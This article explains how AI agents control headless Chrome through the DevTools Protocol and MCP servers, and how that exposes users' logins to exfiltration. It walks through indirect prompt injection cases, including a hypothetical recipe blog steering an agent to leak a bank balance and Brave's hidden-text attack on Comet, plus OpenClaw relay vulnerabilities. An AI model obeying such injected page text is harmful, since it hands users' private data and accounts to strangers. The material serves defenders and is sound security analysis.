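# Headless Chrome under the control of AI agents, and the risk of data exfiltration through the web

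## What is a headless browser, and why do AI agents use one?

A headless browser is a full web browser that a program controls and that runs without a visible window. It fetches pages, runs their scripts, stores cookies and submits forms as a desktop browser does. Developers have run Google's Chrome this way since 2017, mostly to test websites, and AI agents now use it too. In a browser agent, software gives a language model a description or picture of a web page, and the model chooses an action, such as clicking a button or opening an address. The software carries out that action in the browser and returns the result to the model, which then chooses the next action.

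Giving an AI agent control of a browser creates a security risk because the browser may hold a person's private data while it displays text from strangers, and it can send data to any site it can reach. If a stranger's text can steer the model, the private data may end up with the stranger. Security engineers call this data exfiltration, the transfer of data to an unauthorised recipient.

### From a separate program to ordinary Chrome

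Headless mode first appeared in Chrome 59. In *New in Chrome 59*, LePage recommended it for automated tests and for servers, where nobody needs to see the page. Until then, people often ran Chrome on machines without a monitor by using Xvfb, a program that simulates a display in memory. Google's *Headless Chrome shell* notes that headless mode made Xvfb unnecessary.

A program much simpler than a browser can download a web page, but many sites send a nearly empty page and build its contents with scripts. The simpler program would get the HTML as it was before the scripts ran. Kvitek's *Chrome Headless mode* describes a command that makes Chrome parse the HTML, run any scripts that change the page, and then print the result. Agents need a browser to run these scripts, and also to click and type.

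According to Google's *Chrome's Headless mode just got a whole lot better!*, headless Chrome was for its first years a separate browser implementation that Google shipped inside the same program file as regular Chrome. It had its own bugs and could not run extensions, and a test might pass in one mode and fail in the other. The Chrome team set out to merge the two in 2021. The new headless mode arrived with Chrome 112 in early 2023. In this mode, Chrome creates its windows as usual but does not display them, and everything else works without limitation.

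Later in 2023 the team released the old implementation as a standalone program, chrome-headless-shell. Google's documentation for Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, gives the first version as 118, but its page on the shell gives 120. Kvitek (2024) announced the removal of the old mode from Chrome in version 132 in *Removing --headless=old from Chrome*. The shell is still useful for screenshots and scraping (collecting page contents in bulk) because it needs fewer supporting components and is in some ways faster. Google recommends the new mode where accuracy matters because it is the real browser.

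The merger means that headless Chrome now deserves the same caution as desktop Chrome from anyone assessing an agent, because it can use the same logins and reach the same sites.

### What agents use it for

Coding agents use a browser to check their own work. A model can write a web application without finding out whether the page loads or the menu opens. Google's *Chrome DevTools (MCP) for your AI agent* compared this to "programming with a blindfold on" when it introduced a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server in September 2025. An MCP server is a program that offers tools, such as "open this page", to a language model in a standard format. Google's *Streamline your AI coding workflow with Chrome DevTools for agents 1.0* announced the stable version in May 2026. With it, an agent can run automated accessibility checks, simulate a phone or a slow network, and take memory snapshots to find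 leaks. The pages are often the developer's own, which limits the risk, but the same tools can open any page on the web.

Other agents carry out web tasks for a user. *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025) lists shopping, travel planning, research and sorting email among the advertised uses, and describes open-source frameworks such as Browser Use alongside the MCP servers. Many of these tasks require signing in to an account, and agents often fail at that step. Google's *Connect your AI agent to your personal browser with auto-connect* therefore suggests that the user sign in first and then let the agent take over the browser. This solves the sign-in problem, but it also gives the agent the access to the user's accounts that an attacker would want.

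Companies that run many agents at once tend to rent browsers. Cloudflare's *Browser Run* (2026) describes a service that starts headless Chrome on demand in Cloudflare's network. In April 2026 the company raised the default limit from 30 simultaneous browsers to 120, and its *Changelog* records a later rise to 200 for paying customers. Amazon sells a similar service, and AWS's *Interact with web applications using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Browser* stresses that it runs in a container, a sealed-off environment that keeps web activity apart from the customer's own systems. Running the browser in the cloud protects the files on the user's laptop, but it does less to protect accounts, because a cloud browser can hold logins too. In Cloudflare's example of an agent asking for human help, the agent asks someone to log in with their credentials. Customers can also route the browser's requests to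 private services that the public internet cannot reach.

### A bank in one tab, a stranger's page in another

When a user logs in to a bank's website, the bank gives the browser a session cookie, a token that proves the user is already logged in. The browser sends the cookie back with each later request, so the user does not have to type the password again for every page. Chrome keeps the cookie in the user's profile, the directory that also holds the user's other logins, history and settings. An agent that starts Chrome with this profile can therefore see the bank account without logging in, whereas an agent that starts with an empty profile gets the login form.

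The recipe blog cannot look up the user's bank balance, even though both tabs are open in the same browser. The same-origin policy, which dates to 1995 according to the University of Washington, stops scripts from one origin from reading another origin's data. An origin is the scheme, host and port of a web address. Because the bank and the blog have different hosts, they are different origins, and a script on the blog cannot read the bank's page or cookies. The policy also applies when one site embeds another in its page, in what developers call an iframe. Advertisements often appear this way, and the policy keeps a malicious advertisement from reading the email displayed around it. Largely because of such protections, people can now visit an unfamiliar site without worrying much about their other tabs.

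In an ordinary browser, data can still pass from the bank to the blog if the user copies and pastes it. Few people would do that because a recipe told them to, but an agent might. Suppose the user asks an agent to summarise the recipe, and the blog's author has added text telling any AI model that reads the page to look up the balance in the other tab and enter it in the blog's comment form. This is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in content an agent reads so that the agent takes it as an instruction. The attacker needs no direct contact with the model and no access to the user's computer. If the model complies, it reads the bank's page with the user's login and types the balance into the form, and the browser sends it to the blog.

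No script from the blog has read the bank's data, so the browser has enforced the same-origin policy correctly, yet the data has still crossed from one origin to the other. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, describe the agent as an automated channel for such flows and found that existing products frequently violate the policy's intent even when no attacker is involved. An agent may simply carry information from one site to another as part of its task. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, conclude that where an agent can read across origins, the policy is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection.

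### Built-in assistants and browsers driven from outside

Roesner and Kohlbrenner studied consumer browsers with a built-in assistant, as does much of the research in this area. These browsers include OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity's Comet and Google's Chrome with Gemini. The vendor supplies the assistant, and the user normally talks to it while sitting in front of the browser window. With headless Chrome, by contrast, a separate program connects to the browser and sends it commands through the Chrome DevTools Protocol (CDP), the message interface that debugging tools use. Whoever sets up that program decides what the agent may do.

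For the study, researchers tested seven products by hand in January and February 2026 on test websites they had built. Four could read embedded content from another origin: Atlas in its Agent Mode, Chrome with Gemini, Comet, and Anthropic's Claude for Chrome. Microsoft's Copilot in Edge could not read embedded frames, but it read other open tabs without prompting the user. All seven read pages as the logged-in user would see them, although Atlas's Agent Mode did so only after the user switched on a logged-in setting.

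The researchers completed a theft across origins only in Atlas, where they used an outer page to steal data from a page embedded in it, and an embedded page to steal data from the page around it. The other three products had the necessary access, but the simple injected instructions the researchers tried did not work, and they did not aim to develop better ones. The results are therefore good evidence of what these assistants can access but weak evidence of how often attacks succeed, which other experiments have measured directly. The products also change quickly. Gemini gained the ability to type into pages during the study.

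The same basic danger exists with headless Chrome, because the model still reads pages that anyone may have written and can still act with the user's logins. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that agents added to a browser receive the same access to data and credentials as the browser, and recommends extending the same-origin policy to cover them. For an agent outside the browser, access depends on the profile. Google's *Get started with Chrome DevTools for agents* warns that an agent connected to a logged-in session "can effectively act on your behalf". With auto-connect, which attaches an agent to a browser already in use, the agent can reach everything in the profile, including open tabs and cookies.

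The safeguards in vendors' browser assistants carry over only partly, if at all, to a program that drives plain Chrome. Google limits Gemini in Chrome to origins that it judges relevant to the task, though Roesner and Kohlbrenner could not establish how the browser makes that judgement. Anthropic blocks Claude for Chrome from some sensitive sites, including banks. Several assistants need the user's permission before they read a second tab. A program that drives plain Chrome has none of these protections unless its operator adds equivalents. Google's configuration reference for the DevTools server lists options for allowing or blocking particular addresses, but neither is on by default. A model's trained reluctance to obey text on web pages should still apply, since it does not depend on the browser, but how much it helps will vary with the model and the instructions it is given.

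Claude for Chrome falls between the two groups. It is an extension that the user adds to Chrome. It can run its own JavaScript in any page, including pages embedded from other origins, and in that respect it is more like an outside controller than a built-in assistant.

The outside controller starts out safer in one respect. A built-in assistant works in the browser that someone uses every day, whereas Google's DevTools server normally starts a separate Chrome with its own profile. In the example, an agent in that browser would find no open bank account. But the profile persists between sessions by default, so a login that someone enters once for convenience may still be there weeks later. The MCP server for Playwright, Microsoft's browser-automation project, also keeps logins by default. Even an empty profile does not protect information the agent already has. A coding agent may have read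 private source code or received a password in its instructions, and it can type these into a stranger's form even if the browser has no cookies.

### When nobody is watching the screen

An AI agent's browser can run with or without a visible window. The DevTools and Playwright MCP servers both open a visible window unless the operator chooses headless mode, and Playwright's stated reason is that this lets the user see what is happening. The example listing in Playwright's *Sessions & Dashboard*, which documents a command-line tool for coding agents, shows browsers running without a window. Cloud browsers run on machines with no screen.

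A visible Chrome window gives its user some warning. According to Google's *Let your Coding Agent debug your browser session with Chrome DevTools MCP* (2025), Chrome shows a permission dialog each time the MCP server requests a connection to a browser already in use, and it keeps a banner at the top of the window while automated software is in control. The user can also notice that something is wrong and close the browser, for example if they asked for a recipe summary and see their bank tab come to the front.

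This protection is easy to overrate. Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite earlier research in which people did not reliably notice or act on security warnings, and frequent permission requests wore them down. The malicious instructions may also be invisible. Vardanyan describes a demonstration against Comet in which the security team at Brave, a rival browser maker, hid instructions as white text on a white background. When a user asked for a summary of the page, the agent searched their email for one-time passwords. Anyone watching would have seen the agent's actions but not what caused them. An agent can also complete several actions while its user briefly looks away.

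Without a viewer, even that chance of stopping the agent disappears. Safeguards that rely on human approval also need a new design, because there may be nobody there to give it. The operator can have the software refuse approval requests, grant them automatically, or send them to a person elsewhere. Cloudflare and Playwright support the last option with live views of running browsers, in which a person can take over the mouse and keyboard. This works for a handful of sessions, but Cloudflare acknowledges that with a large fleet "you can't watch every session". It also offers recordings, which the operator has to switch on when starting the browser. These capture page changes, input and navigation, and Cloudflare has since added network requests. The replay is available only after the session closes, and by then any data the agent sent to the recipe blog has already arrived.

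## How does an agent control Chrome through the debugging protocol?

Pressing F12 in Chrome opens a developer panel that can inspect the page, list its network requests and run scripts in it. The panel runs separately from the page and exchanges messages with the browser using the Chrome DevTools Protocol (CDP). An agent's software connects instead of the panel and sends the same kinds of messages, whether or not Chrome has a visible window.

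CDP was designed for developers debugging web pages, not for agents, which helps explain why Chrome typically treats a connected program as trusted. Browserbase's *What is CDP (Chrome DevTools Protocol)?*, a beginner's guide from a company that rents out cloud browsers, traces the protocol to Chrome's launch in 2008. Chrome's inspector came from WebKit, the browser engine it then shared with Safari, and the team needed a way to run the inspector separately from the page. The protocol got its current name after Google split its own engine from WebKit in 2013.

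### Commands, replies and events

CDP divides the browser's functions into domains. The Page domain covers navigation, Network covers requests and responses, Runtime runs JavaScript, and Input sends mouse and keyboard actions. Chromium's *Chrome DevTools Protocol Contribution Guidelines* distinguish each domain's commands, which the controlling program (the client) sends to the browser, from its events, which the browser sends back when something happens.

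Each message is a piece of JSON, a text format that stores data as named fields. This command opens a page:

```json
{"id": 1, "method": "Page.navigate",
 "params": {"url": "https://example.com/soup"}}
```

The method field names the domain and the command, and params holds the details, here the address to open. The client chooses the id. Chrome puts the same number in its reply, so the client can send many commands at once and still match each reply to its command:

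```json
{"id": 1, "result": {"frameId": "F1", "loaderId": "L1"}}
```

The frameId identifies the part of the tab that navigated, and the loaderId identifies this load. The reply can arrive before the page has finished loading, so the client waits for a separate event, Page.loadEventFired, which has no id because it isn't a reply to a command. Chrome sends a domain's events only after the client has enabled them, in this case with Page.enable, so a client that skips this step can wait indefinitely.

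### Finding the browser and attaching to a page

One way to connect the client is to start Chrome with a debugging port, a numbered network port on which Chrome accepts CDP connections. Examples usually use port 9222. The client first requests the path /json/version on that port. According to Google's *Chrome DevTools Protocol*, Chrome answers with its version and a field called webSocketDebuggerUrl, which contains the address of a WebSocket, a connection that stays open so that both sides can send messages at any time. If the operator sets the port number to 0, Chrome picks a free port and writes the browser's address to a file in the profile directory.

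A second path, /json/list, returns the things the client can attach to, which CDP calls targets. Tabs are targets, as are workers, which are scripts that run in the background. The browser itself is also a target, for commands that affect all of it. Each entry gives the target's type, title, current address and its own WebSocket address.

When a client attaches to a target, it opens a session. It could use a separate WebSocket for each target, but most software now sends everything over one. In this arrangement, which Google's *Target Domain* calls "flat" access, attaching returns a sessionId, which the client includes in each later message to identify the target. Since version 63, Chrome has let several clients connect at the same time.

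One tab can contain several targets. Chrome keeps pages from different sites in separate processes, so an advertisement from another site embedded in the recipe page may appear in CDP as a separate target. The same-origin policy does not stop a client from attaching to both the page and the advertisement and reading each through its own session.

A client can also control Chrome through a pipe instead of a port. A pipe is a private channel that the operating system sets up between two programs. The client creates the pipe and passes Chrome its ends when starting the browser. On Linux and macOS, Chrome reads commands from file descriptor 3 and writes replies to file descriptor 4, according to a comment in *BrowserLogsPipeBrowserProcessLauncher.cs*, a source file from Microsoft's Aspire project. The messages are the same as on a port. Unlike a port, which any program on the machine can try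 to connect to, a pipe has no address for other programs to find.

A client that uses the pipe has to start Chrome itself and cannot join a browser that is already running, so libraries support both pipes and ports. An older version of Google's Puppeteer library, preserved in the source code of Cobalt, used a pipe if the programmer asked for one and otherwise let Chrome choose a free port. Two setups with identical tools can connect differently, so someone assessing an agent should check which connection it uses.

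### One step, from tool call to observation

Suppose a user asks an agent how long the soup on a recipe page takes to cook. The agent uses Google's Chrome DevTools MCP server, which controls Chrome through Puppeteer. The model produces a tool call rather than CDP commands. This call is a structured request that names the tool navigate_page and gives the page's address. The agent software passes it to the MCP server, which normally runs on the same machine and starts Chrome if it is not already running.

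According to Osmani's *Give your AI eyes* (2025), the server then translates the tool call into CDP through Puppeteer, which also waits for the page. Puppeteer sends the Page.navigate command shown above, with the tab's sessionId. Chrome then requests the page, attaching any cookies that the profile holds for the site, and runs the page's scripts.

While the page loads, Chrome sends a stream of events. Each image, script or other resource typically produces one event when Chrome sends the request, another when the response starts, and a third when the transfer finishes, and a page can have hundreds of resources. The library uses such events to work out when the page is ready, but the model receives only the result of its navigation call unless it also calls a tool that lists network requests.

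To find the cooking time, the model calls a second tool, take_snapshot. Google's *Chrome DevTools MCP Tool Reference* describes the result as a text version of the page based on its accessibility tree, the structure that Chrome prepares for screen readers. Puppeteer's older code fetches that tree with a single command, which looks like this with its sessionId:

```json
{"id": 2, "sessionId": "S1",
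 "method": "Accessibility.getFullAXTree", "params": {}}
```

Chrome's reply is a long list of nodes, one for each heading, paragraph, button and so on. In shortened form, the node for the recipe's title would be:

```json
{"nodeId": "7", "ignored": false,
 "role": {"type": "role", "value": "heading"},
 "name": {"type": "computedString", "value": "Lentil soup"}}
```

The server turns the list into compact text, gives each element an identifier, and returns the text to the agent software. The software adds this text to the model's context, the input the model uses to choose its next action. The model finds "Cook for 25 minutes" there and answers the user.

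If the task had required a click, the model would have called the click tool with a button's identifier. The library would then have looked up the button's position and sent mouse events through the Input domain. CDP can deliver a click to a position on the page, but as Browserbase points out, it cannot determine which element to click or whether the result counts as success. The model and the software around it make those decisions.

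Indirect prompt injection takes effect between the snapshot and the next tool call, when the page's text is in the model's context together with the user's request. If that text causes the model to open another address, the server sends an ordinary Page.navigate command, which doesn't show whether the navigation originated with the user or the page. Chromium advises clients to be prepared for data from malicious web pages. For an ordinary program this mostly means checking the data's format, but a model also has to avoid following instructions in it.

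### What a snapshot or a screenshot puts before the model

The text form of a page differs a little between tools. In the format that Playwright's *Snapshots* documents, the recipe page might look like this:

```text
- heading "Lentil soup" [level=1] [ref=e3]
- text: Cook for 25 minutes
- textbox "Leave a comment" [ref=e9]
- button "Post" [ref=e10]
```

The model can type into the comment box by passing e9 to a tool. These references are valid only until the page changes. If the model uses an old one, the tool returns an error with an instruction to take a new snapshot, so Playwright's server attaches a fresh snapshot to the result of most actions. The agent therefore rereads the page after almost every action, and text that a script adds halfway through a task reaches the model without anyone requesting a snapshot. An operator can turn off automatic snapshots, and the model can limit a snapshot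 to part of the page or search it for specific words.

A screenshot gives the model an image instead. CDP also has a command for this, which returns the image as text in an encoding called base64 because JSON can't hold raw image data. The model must be able to interpret images, and to click on something it may have to estimate the coordinates. Playwright recommends snapshots because they use fewer tokens, the units of text or image data that a model processes, and because their references identify elements exactly. Google's tool reference also recommends them over screenshots. Playwright suggests adding a screenshot where appearance matters, for example on a page with charts.

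The two methods also select different content, which matters more for security than cost or reliability. Chromium's protocol definition lists the reasons Chrome may leave a node out of the accessibility tree. They include that the page does not render the node or that the page's author has hidden it from screen readers, but not that the node is hard to see. *a11y-debugging*, a set of instructions for agents that use Chrome's tools, notes that making an element fully transparent affects screen readers differently from removing it from the display.

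| Content on the page | Chrome's accessibility tree | Screenshot |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary visible text | Included | Included |
| Text below the visible area | Included | Only in a full-page screenshot |
| Transparent text, or white text on white | Included | Not visible |
| Text that the page does not display at all | Left out | Not visible |
| Visible text marked as hidden from screen readers | Left out | Included |
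| Written description of an image | Included | Not visible |
| Words inside an image or a drawn chart | Left out, unless the page describes them | Included |

White-on-white text, which Brave's team used against Comet, therefore reaches a model that reads snapshots. Instructions can also be hidden in an image's written description. Using screenshots instead would remove both hiding places, but it would expose the model to words drawn inside pictures, and the model may notice faint text that a person overlooks. An agent that uses both snapshots and screenshots is exposed to both kinds of hidden instruction. Neither method protects against visible instructions, such as a comment under the recipe.

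Snapshots can also mix text from several origins. Chrome returns the tree for one frame at a time, but Playwright joins the frames and marks an element in the first embedded frame with a reference such as f1e12. The prefix shows that the element comes from an embedded frame but not the frame's origin, and a model has little reason to treat the text differently.

Page content can also reach the model through its list of tools. WebMCP, an experimental standard, lets a website register tools for visiting agents, and Playwright's server passes them on to the model. The site writes each tool's name and description, and Playwright tells developers to treat these as untrusted input. This is sensible because a model normally relies on tool descriptions to learn how it should act.

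### The software between the model and Chrome

Few developers write CDP messages by hand. The format is simple, but the client must track targets and sessions that appear and disappear while commands are still running. Loading a new page destroys the old page's script environment and invalidates every reference the client held to objects in it. Libraries such as Puppeteer and Playwright handle this, and MCP servers add a layer on top that a language model can use.

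| Software | What it provides | How it reaches Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Puppeteer (Google, 2017) | A JavaScript library for browser scripts | Sends CDP |
| Playwright (Microsoft, 2020) | A library in several languages that also drives Firefox and WebKit | Sends CDP |
| Playwright MCP (Microsoft) | Browser tools for a model, with text snapshots | Uses Playwright |
| Chrome DevTools for agents (Google, preview September 2025, version 1.0 May 2026) | Browser and debugging tools for a model | Uses Puppeteer |
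| Browser Use | A framework for building browser agents in Python | Sends CDP; used Playwright until August 2025 |

Several of Puppeteer's main engineers left Google for Microsoft and started Playwright there, which may be why the two libraries feel alike to a programmer. Puppeteer is closely tied to Chrome, while Playwright uses one set of functions to control different browsers.

In principle, an MCP server narrows what the model can request by giving it a list of named tools instead of CDP's full range. Google's list grew from 29 tools in February 2026 to 45 in its documentation for version 1.1.1, *Chrome DevTools for agents*, although some groups are off by default. A reduced mode offers only three tools, for navigation, screenshots and running scripts.

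An agent with few tools can still have broad access if that last tool is among them. A model that can run any JavaScript in a page can read the page's text, fill in its forms and make network requests, even without separate tools for those actions. Playwright's server has a more powerful tool, browser_run_code_unsafe, which runs code in the server process, outside the browser. Playwright's developers consider this equivalent to remote code execution, the ability to run arbitrary programs on someone else's machine, and say that only trusted clients should have it. Anyone reviewing an agent's tools should look for these two first.

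Some developers have removed the layer between their agent and CDP. Browser Use originally controlled Chrome through Playwright, but in August 2025 it switched to sending CDP commands itself. Sweeting's *Closer to the Metal* gives several reasons for the change, one of which is speed. Browser Use is a Python framework, but the core of Playwright runs in Node.js, a separate environment for JavaScript programs, so every command had to pass through a Node.js process on its way to Chrome. To describe a page to a model, Browser Use makes thousands of small queries about the position, visibility and other properties of elements, and the extra hop slowed each one.

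In this arrangement, three programs also kept separate records of the browser's state, and those records could stop matching. When a tab crashed, the Node.js process sometimes waited forever for a reply, and the developers had to kill it and reconnect. Such failures might affect only 1% of cases, but an agent that takes many steps is more likely to encounter one. Playwright also crashed reliably when taking full-page screenshots of pages more than about 16,000 pixels tall.

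Browser Use also moved to direct CDP for control over embedded pages. It now records which target and frame each element belongs to, so it can send a click to the right place even when the element is inside another site's frame. It also listens for events throughout a task, so it can notice, for instance, a download that starts by itself. Previously, it updated its picture of the page only between actions.

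Sweeting reports a large gain in speed but gives no measurements, and the post is a company's account of its own decision. Sweeting acknowledges that Browser Use must now handle all the crashes and special cases itself, including the roughly half that Playwright dealt with well. The company's reasons also apply less to other projects. For example, Playwright MCP already runs in Node.js, so it avoids the extra hop from Python.

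The switch also matters for defenders, though Sweeting does not discuss this. A restriction built into Playwright or an MCP server's tools does not affect a client that sends CDP commands directly. Restrictions on the browser or the network apply whichever library the agent uses.

### Which browser the agent connects to, and with which logins

The same tools can operate very different browsers. The operator chooses one when configuring the connection, often with a single option.

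| Browser | How the agent connects | Logins it can use |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh profile | The server starts Chrome with a temporary profile | None at first, unless the operator loads saved ones |
| Profile kept for automation | The server starts Chrome with the same profile each time | Those still valid from earlier automated sessions |
| The user's running browser | Through Chrome's remote debugging setting or an extension | The user's own logins in that profile |
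| Cloud browser | Through a WebSocket address, usually with a secret | Those that the customer has set up or someone has entered there |

A fresh profile is the most cautious choice. Google's and Playwright's servers both provide one through their "isolated" option and discard it afterwards. An isolated browser can still be logged in to websites. Playwright's *Profile & State* explains how to save the cookies from a logged-in session to a file and load them into an isolated browser later. Anyone who obtains that file may be able to use the sessions without a password, so the file needs the same protection as a password.

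Without the isolated option, both servers use a profile kept for automation. Google's server shares one profile directory among all its instances, so if a developer logs in to a company dashboard while working on one project, an agent working on an unrelated project the next week may still have access to that login. Playwright's server prevents this by creating a separate profile for each workspace, which is roughly each project folder. It closes a headless browser after an hour without tool calls, but the cookies are still on disk when the next call restarts the browser.

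Operators sometimes start Chrome themselves with a debugging port and give the server its address. Chrome then requires a profile directory other than the default one, so the agent can't use the user's everyday logins unless someone copies them in. Google suggests this method when the agent runs in a sandbox, a restricted environment, but the browser has to run outside it. The sandbox then restricts the agent's own process but not the browser, which keeps whatever file and network access it has outside.

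An agent gets the most access by connecting to the user's running browser. Google's auto-connect option, available since Chrome 144, attaches to the default profile if the user has several open. Playwright's *Connecting to Browsers* describes a similar connection and an extension that links the server to existing tabs. It recommends the extension for sites with two-factor authentication, where the user has to confirm a login with a phone or similar device. Once the user has logged in, the agent can use the session because the site has already issued its cookie.

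With the extension, the user picks the tab that the agent will work in, as a walkthrough on debbie.codes shows. This gives limited protection, because the tab belongs to the user's profile and an agent that can navigate it can open any site where the user is logged in, such as a bank. The extension also normally asks the user to approve each connection, but Playwright provides a token that lets a server connect without approval.

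An agent reaches a cloud browser over the internet through a WebSocket address. Google and Playwright let the operator attach extra headers to the connection request, such as one containing an access token. Depending on the host, the token may be in a header or in the address itself. Anyone who has it can send the browser the same commands as the agent, so it should stay out of shared code and the model's context. The browser has only the logins that the customer loads from a saved profile or that someone enters during a session, not those on the user's laptop.

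## What does a debugging connection expose, and who can open one?

A program that connects to Chrome through CDP gains control of the whole browser, even if it needs only one tab. CDP does not separate clients by privilege, so a test script and an agent's server get the same access. *When your user is an AI agent*, a personal post by a developer who worked on Google's DevTools server, calls the protocol "a full-access admin API for the browser". The safety of an agent's browser therefore depends heavily on which programs can open a connection.

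### What a connected program can read and change

Session cookies are often the most valuable data exposed. A stolen one often works on another computer until the site ends the session. A website can mark a cookie HttpOnly so that malicious scripts on its pages can't read it, but a single CDP command returns every site's cookies, including the HttpOnly ones.

The client can also attach to any open tab and read the page as the logged-in user sees it. It can run JavaScript there, which gives it access to the page's local and session storage, where some web applications keep login tokens. A script that the client runs in a bank's page can do whatever the bank's own scripts can do, such as requesting a list of recent payments. The client can intercept the tab's network traffic too.

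The difference from an ordinary web page is large:

| | A script on the recipe blog | A CDP client |
|---|---|---|
| Cookies | The blog's own, except HttpOnly ones | Every site's, including HttpOnly ones |
| Page contents | Pages from the blog's origin | Every open tab |
| Local and session storage | The blog's own | That of any page in which the client runs a script |
| Running scripts | In the blog's pages | In any tab |
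| Network traffic | Its own requests, and the replies that other sites let it read | The traffic of any tab it attaches to |

Two other web protections don't help much against a CDP client, because they guard web pages against each other and the client is not a web page. A site can publish a content security policy (CSP) to limit which scripts may run on its pages, but according to the post, Chrome runs a CDP client's scripts regardless of the page's CSP. Browsers also follow rules called CORS to decide when one site's scripts may read another site's replies. These rules don't apply to the cookie command, because it isn't a request from one site to another.

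An operator can restrict the tools through which a model uses this authority. Google's DevTools server has an option that disables its script tools and blocks addresses that can contain code, such as those that begin with "javascript:". Another option removes sensitive headers, the fields of a network message that can carry cookies and access tokens, before the server returns network data to the agent's software. Both restrictions are off by default. They apply only to that server, so they do not limit other programs that connect to the same Chrome.

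### Every program on the machine gets the same access

Chrome's debugging port accepts connections only from the machine Chrome runs on, so someone elsewhere on the internet can't connect to it directly. Chromium's source code sets the port to listen on 127.0.0.1, the loopback address a computer uses to contact itself, or on the IPv6 equivalent if that fails. A program on the same machine can connect without a password or key.

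The WebSocket address that a client needs contains a long random identifier. Chrome gives this identifier to any program that requests /json/version on the port, so it is not secret and does not restrict who can connect.

Suppose a developer starts Chrome with a debugging port so that an agent can test a website, and logs in to the company's dashboard in that browser. A week later, the developer installs a software package that contains malware. The malware can connect to the port, copy the dashboard's session cookie and disconnect. Chrome serves several clients at once, so the agent keeps working and nothing looks wrong. Even perfect resistance to prompt injection would not have prevented the theft, because the malware never had to deceive the model.

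The post argues that this risk is comparable to letting a tool use the terminal. Developers already let installation scripts run arbitrary programs, and an agent with a terminal could read Chrome's cookie file from disk. The argument is fair for ordinary files but weaker for cookies, because Chrome encrypts them on disk and relies on the operating system to protect the key, for instance through the Keychain on macOS. A program that opens the cookie file still has to get past that protection, whereas a CDP client receives the cookies from Chrome already decrypted.

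The port also gives programs a way around the operating system's limits on access to a profile. On a shared server, file permissions normally keep one user's programs out of another user's profile, but a loopback port accepts connections from any user's programs. Similarly, a sandbox may block a program from reading the profile's files but still let it connect to local ports. An operator can avoid both problems by using a pipe instead.

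### Separate contexts in one browser do not separate agents

One Chrome process can hold several browser contexts, each with its own cookies and storage, much like an incognito window beside a normal one. Google's DevTools server can create these contexts. The developers added the feature so that an agent could, for example, test a chat application with two users logged in at the same time, each in a separate context.

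Any client connected to Chrome can list the tabs in every context and attach to them, so giving each agent its own context does not keep the agents apart. Contexts separate the browser's data, but they don't restrict the programs that control the browser. If a company ran one Chrome for two customers, with a context for each customer's agent, software working for one customer could read the other's pages. This could happen by mistake, for example if the software attached to the wrong tab.

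For shared environments, the post recommends a separate Chrome process with its own data directory for each user. A client connected to one process then can't list another process's tabs. But if two processes open debugging ports on the same machine, a program can still connect to both, so the operator needs to separate the connections as well as the profiles.

### How OpenClaw exposed the protocol by accident

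Agent software often uses a relay to pass CDP messages between itself and Chrome. This helps when the agent can't reach the browser's port directly, for instance because the browser runs in a sandbox. Only the relay connects to Chrome, so the relay's developers have to decide who may connect to the relay. OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that people run on their own machines, had several flaws in this kind of access control in 2026. Each has a number in the CVE system, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, and a severity score out of 10 on the CVSS scale.

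In versions before 2026.4.10, the relay for OpenClaw's sandboxed browser could listen on 0.0.0.0, meaning it accepted connections on all of the machine's network interfaces. Chrome restricts debugging connections to the local machine, but the relay would forward messages from outside, so a person on the same office network might have been able to control the browser. GitHub's *GHSA-525J-HQQ2-66R4* (2026), the project's advisory for this flaw (CVE-2026-43581), describes a fix that restricts the source addresses by default. OpenClaw now listens more widely only if the operator configures it to.

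The project's advisory rates the flaw as high severity, but VulnCheck's *Chrome DevTools Protocol Exposure via Overly Broad CDP Relay Binding* rates it as critical, with a score of 9.0. Both ratings assume an attacker on a nearby network. The project also assumed that the attacker would first need some access rights and that the harm would stay within the affected system. VulnCheck, the company that assigned the CVE number, assumed that the attacker would need no rights and that the harm would reach other systems. VulnCheck's view of the harm is more convincing for a browser with logins, since those logins give access to accounts elsewhere, but the project's view is reasonable for one without logins.

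OpenClaw's developers had already fixed a similar mistake in another relay, the one for its Chrome extension. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-28395* (2026), the software treated 0.0.0.0 as a loopback address, so an operator who entered it could expose the relay to the network. Version 2026.2.12 fixed this, about two months of releases before the fix for the sandboxed browser.

The extension's relay also had a flaw that a website could exploit (CVE-2026-28458). A script on a web page can open a WebSocket to another host, including the visitor's own machine. The browser adds an Origin header naming the site the script came from, and the receiving program is supposed to use it to reject unwanted sites. According to GitHub's *GHSA-MR32-VWC2-5J6H* (2026), OpenClaw's relay checked that each connection came from the local machine, but a website's script runs in a browser on that machine, so its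 connection passed the check. The relay required no password or token and did not reject connections from websites.

Anyone with the extension installed and active could be attacked just by visiting a malicious site. If the recipe blog had been malicious, its script could have connected to the relay, copied the bank's session cookie and run code in the bank's tab. The same-origin policy exists to prevent this, but the relay would have let the blog bypass it. Like the malware in the earlier example, this attack doesn't involve a language model.

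OpenClaw's developers fixed the flaw in version 2026.2.1 by requiring a secret unique to each installation. The relay now also rejects connections from websites and accepts clients only while the extension is connected. The Spanish cybersecurity institute's *CVE-2026-28458* (2026) gives scores of 7.4 on the current CVSS scale and 8.1 on the older one, both high. The NVD (2026), the US government's vulnerability database, shows that VulnCheck revised its assumptions a day after publication, adding that the user must visit the site and raising the rating for the attacker's ability to alter data from none to high. The revision makes sense because a client that can run scripts in the bank's tab can alter data as well as read it.

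Another flaw (CVE-2026-43576) affected how OpenClaw found a browser. OpenClaw requested /json/version and connected to the WebSocket address in the reply without properly checking it, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-43576* (2026). An attacker who controlled the reply could make OpenClaw connect to a different host, possibly a private service that OpenClaw could reach but the attacker could not. This is called server-side request forgery, because the attacker causes someone else's server to make the request. OpenClaw would not catch it by checking only the address it sent the request to.

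The developers fixed this in version 2026.4.5, which checks the second address again before connecting. OSV rates the flaw medium, at 4.9, partly because the attacker must already have some access and the direct harm is limited to exposing data on other systems. Corgea's *OpenClaw* rates it high, at 7.7, apparently on the older scale.

| Flaw | Affected versions | Severity | Main change in the fix |
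|---|---|---|---|
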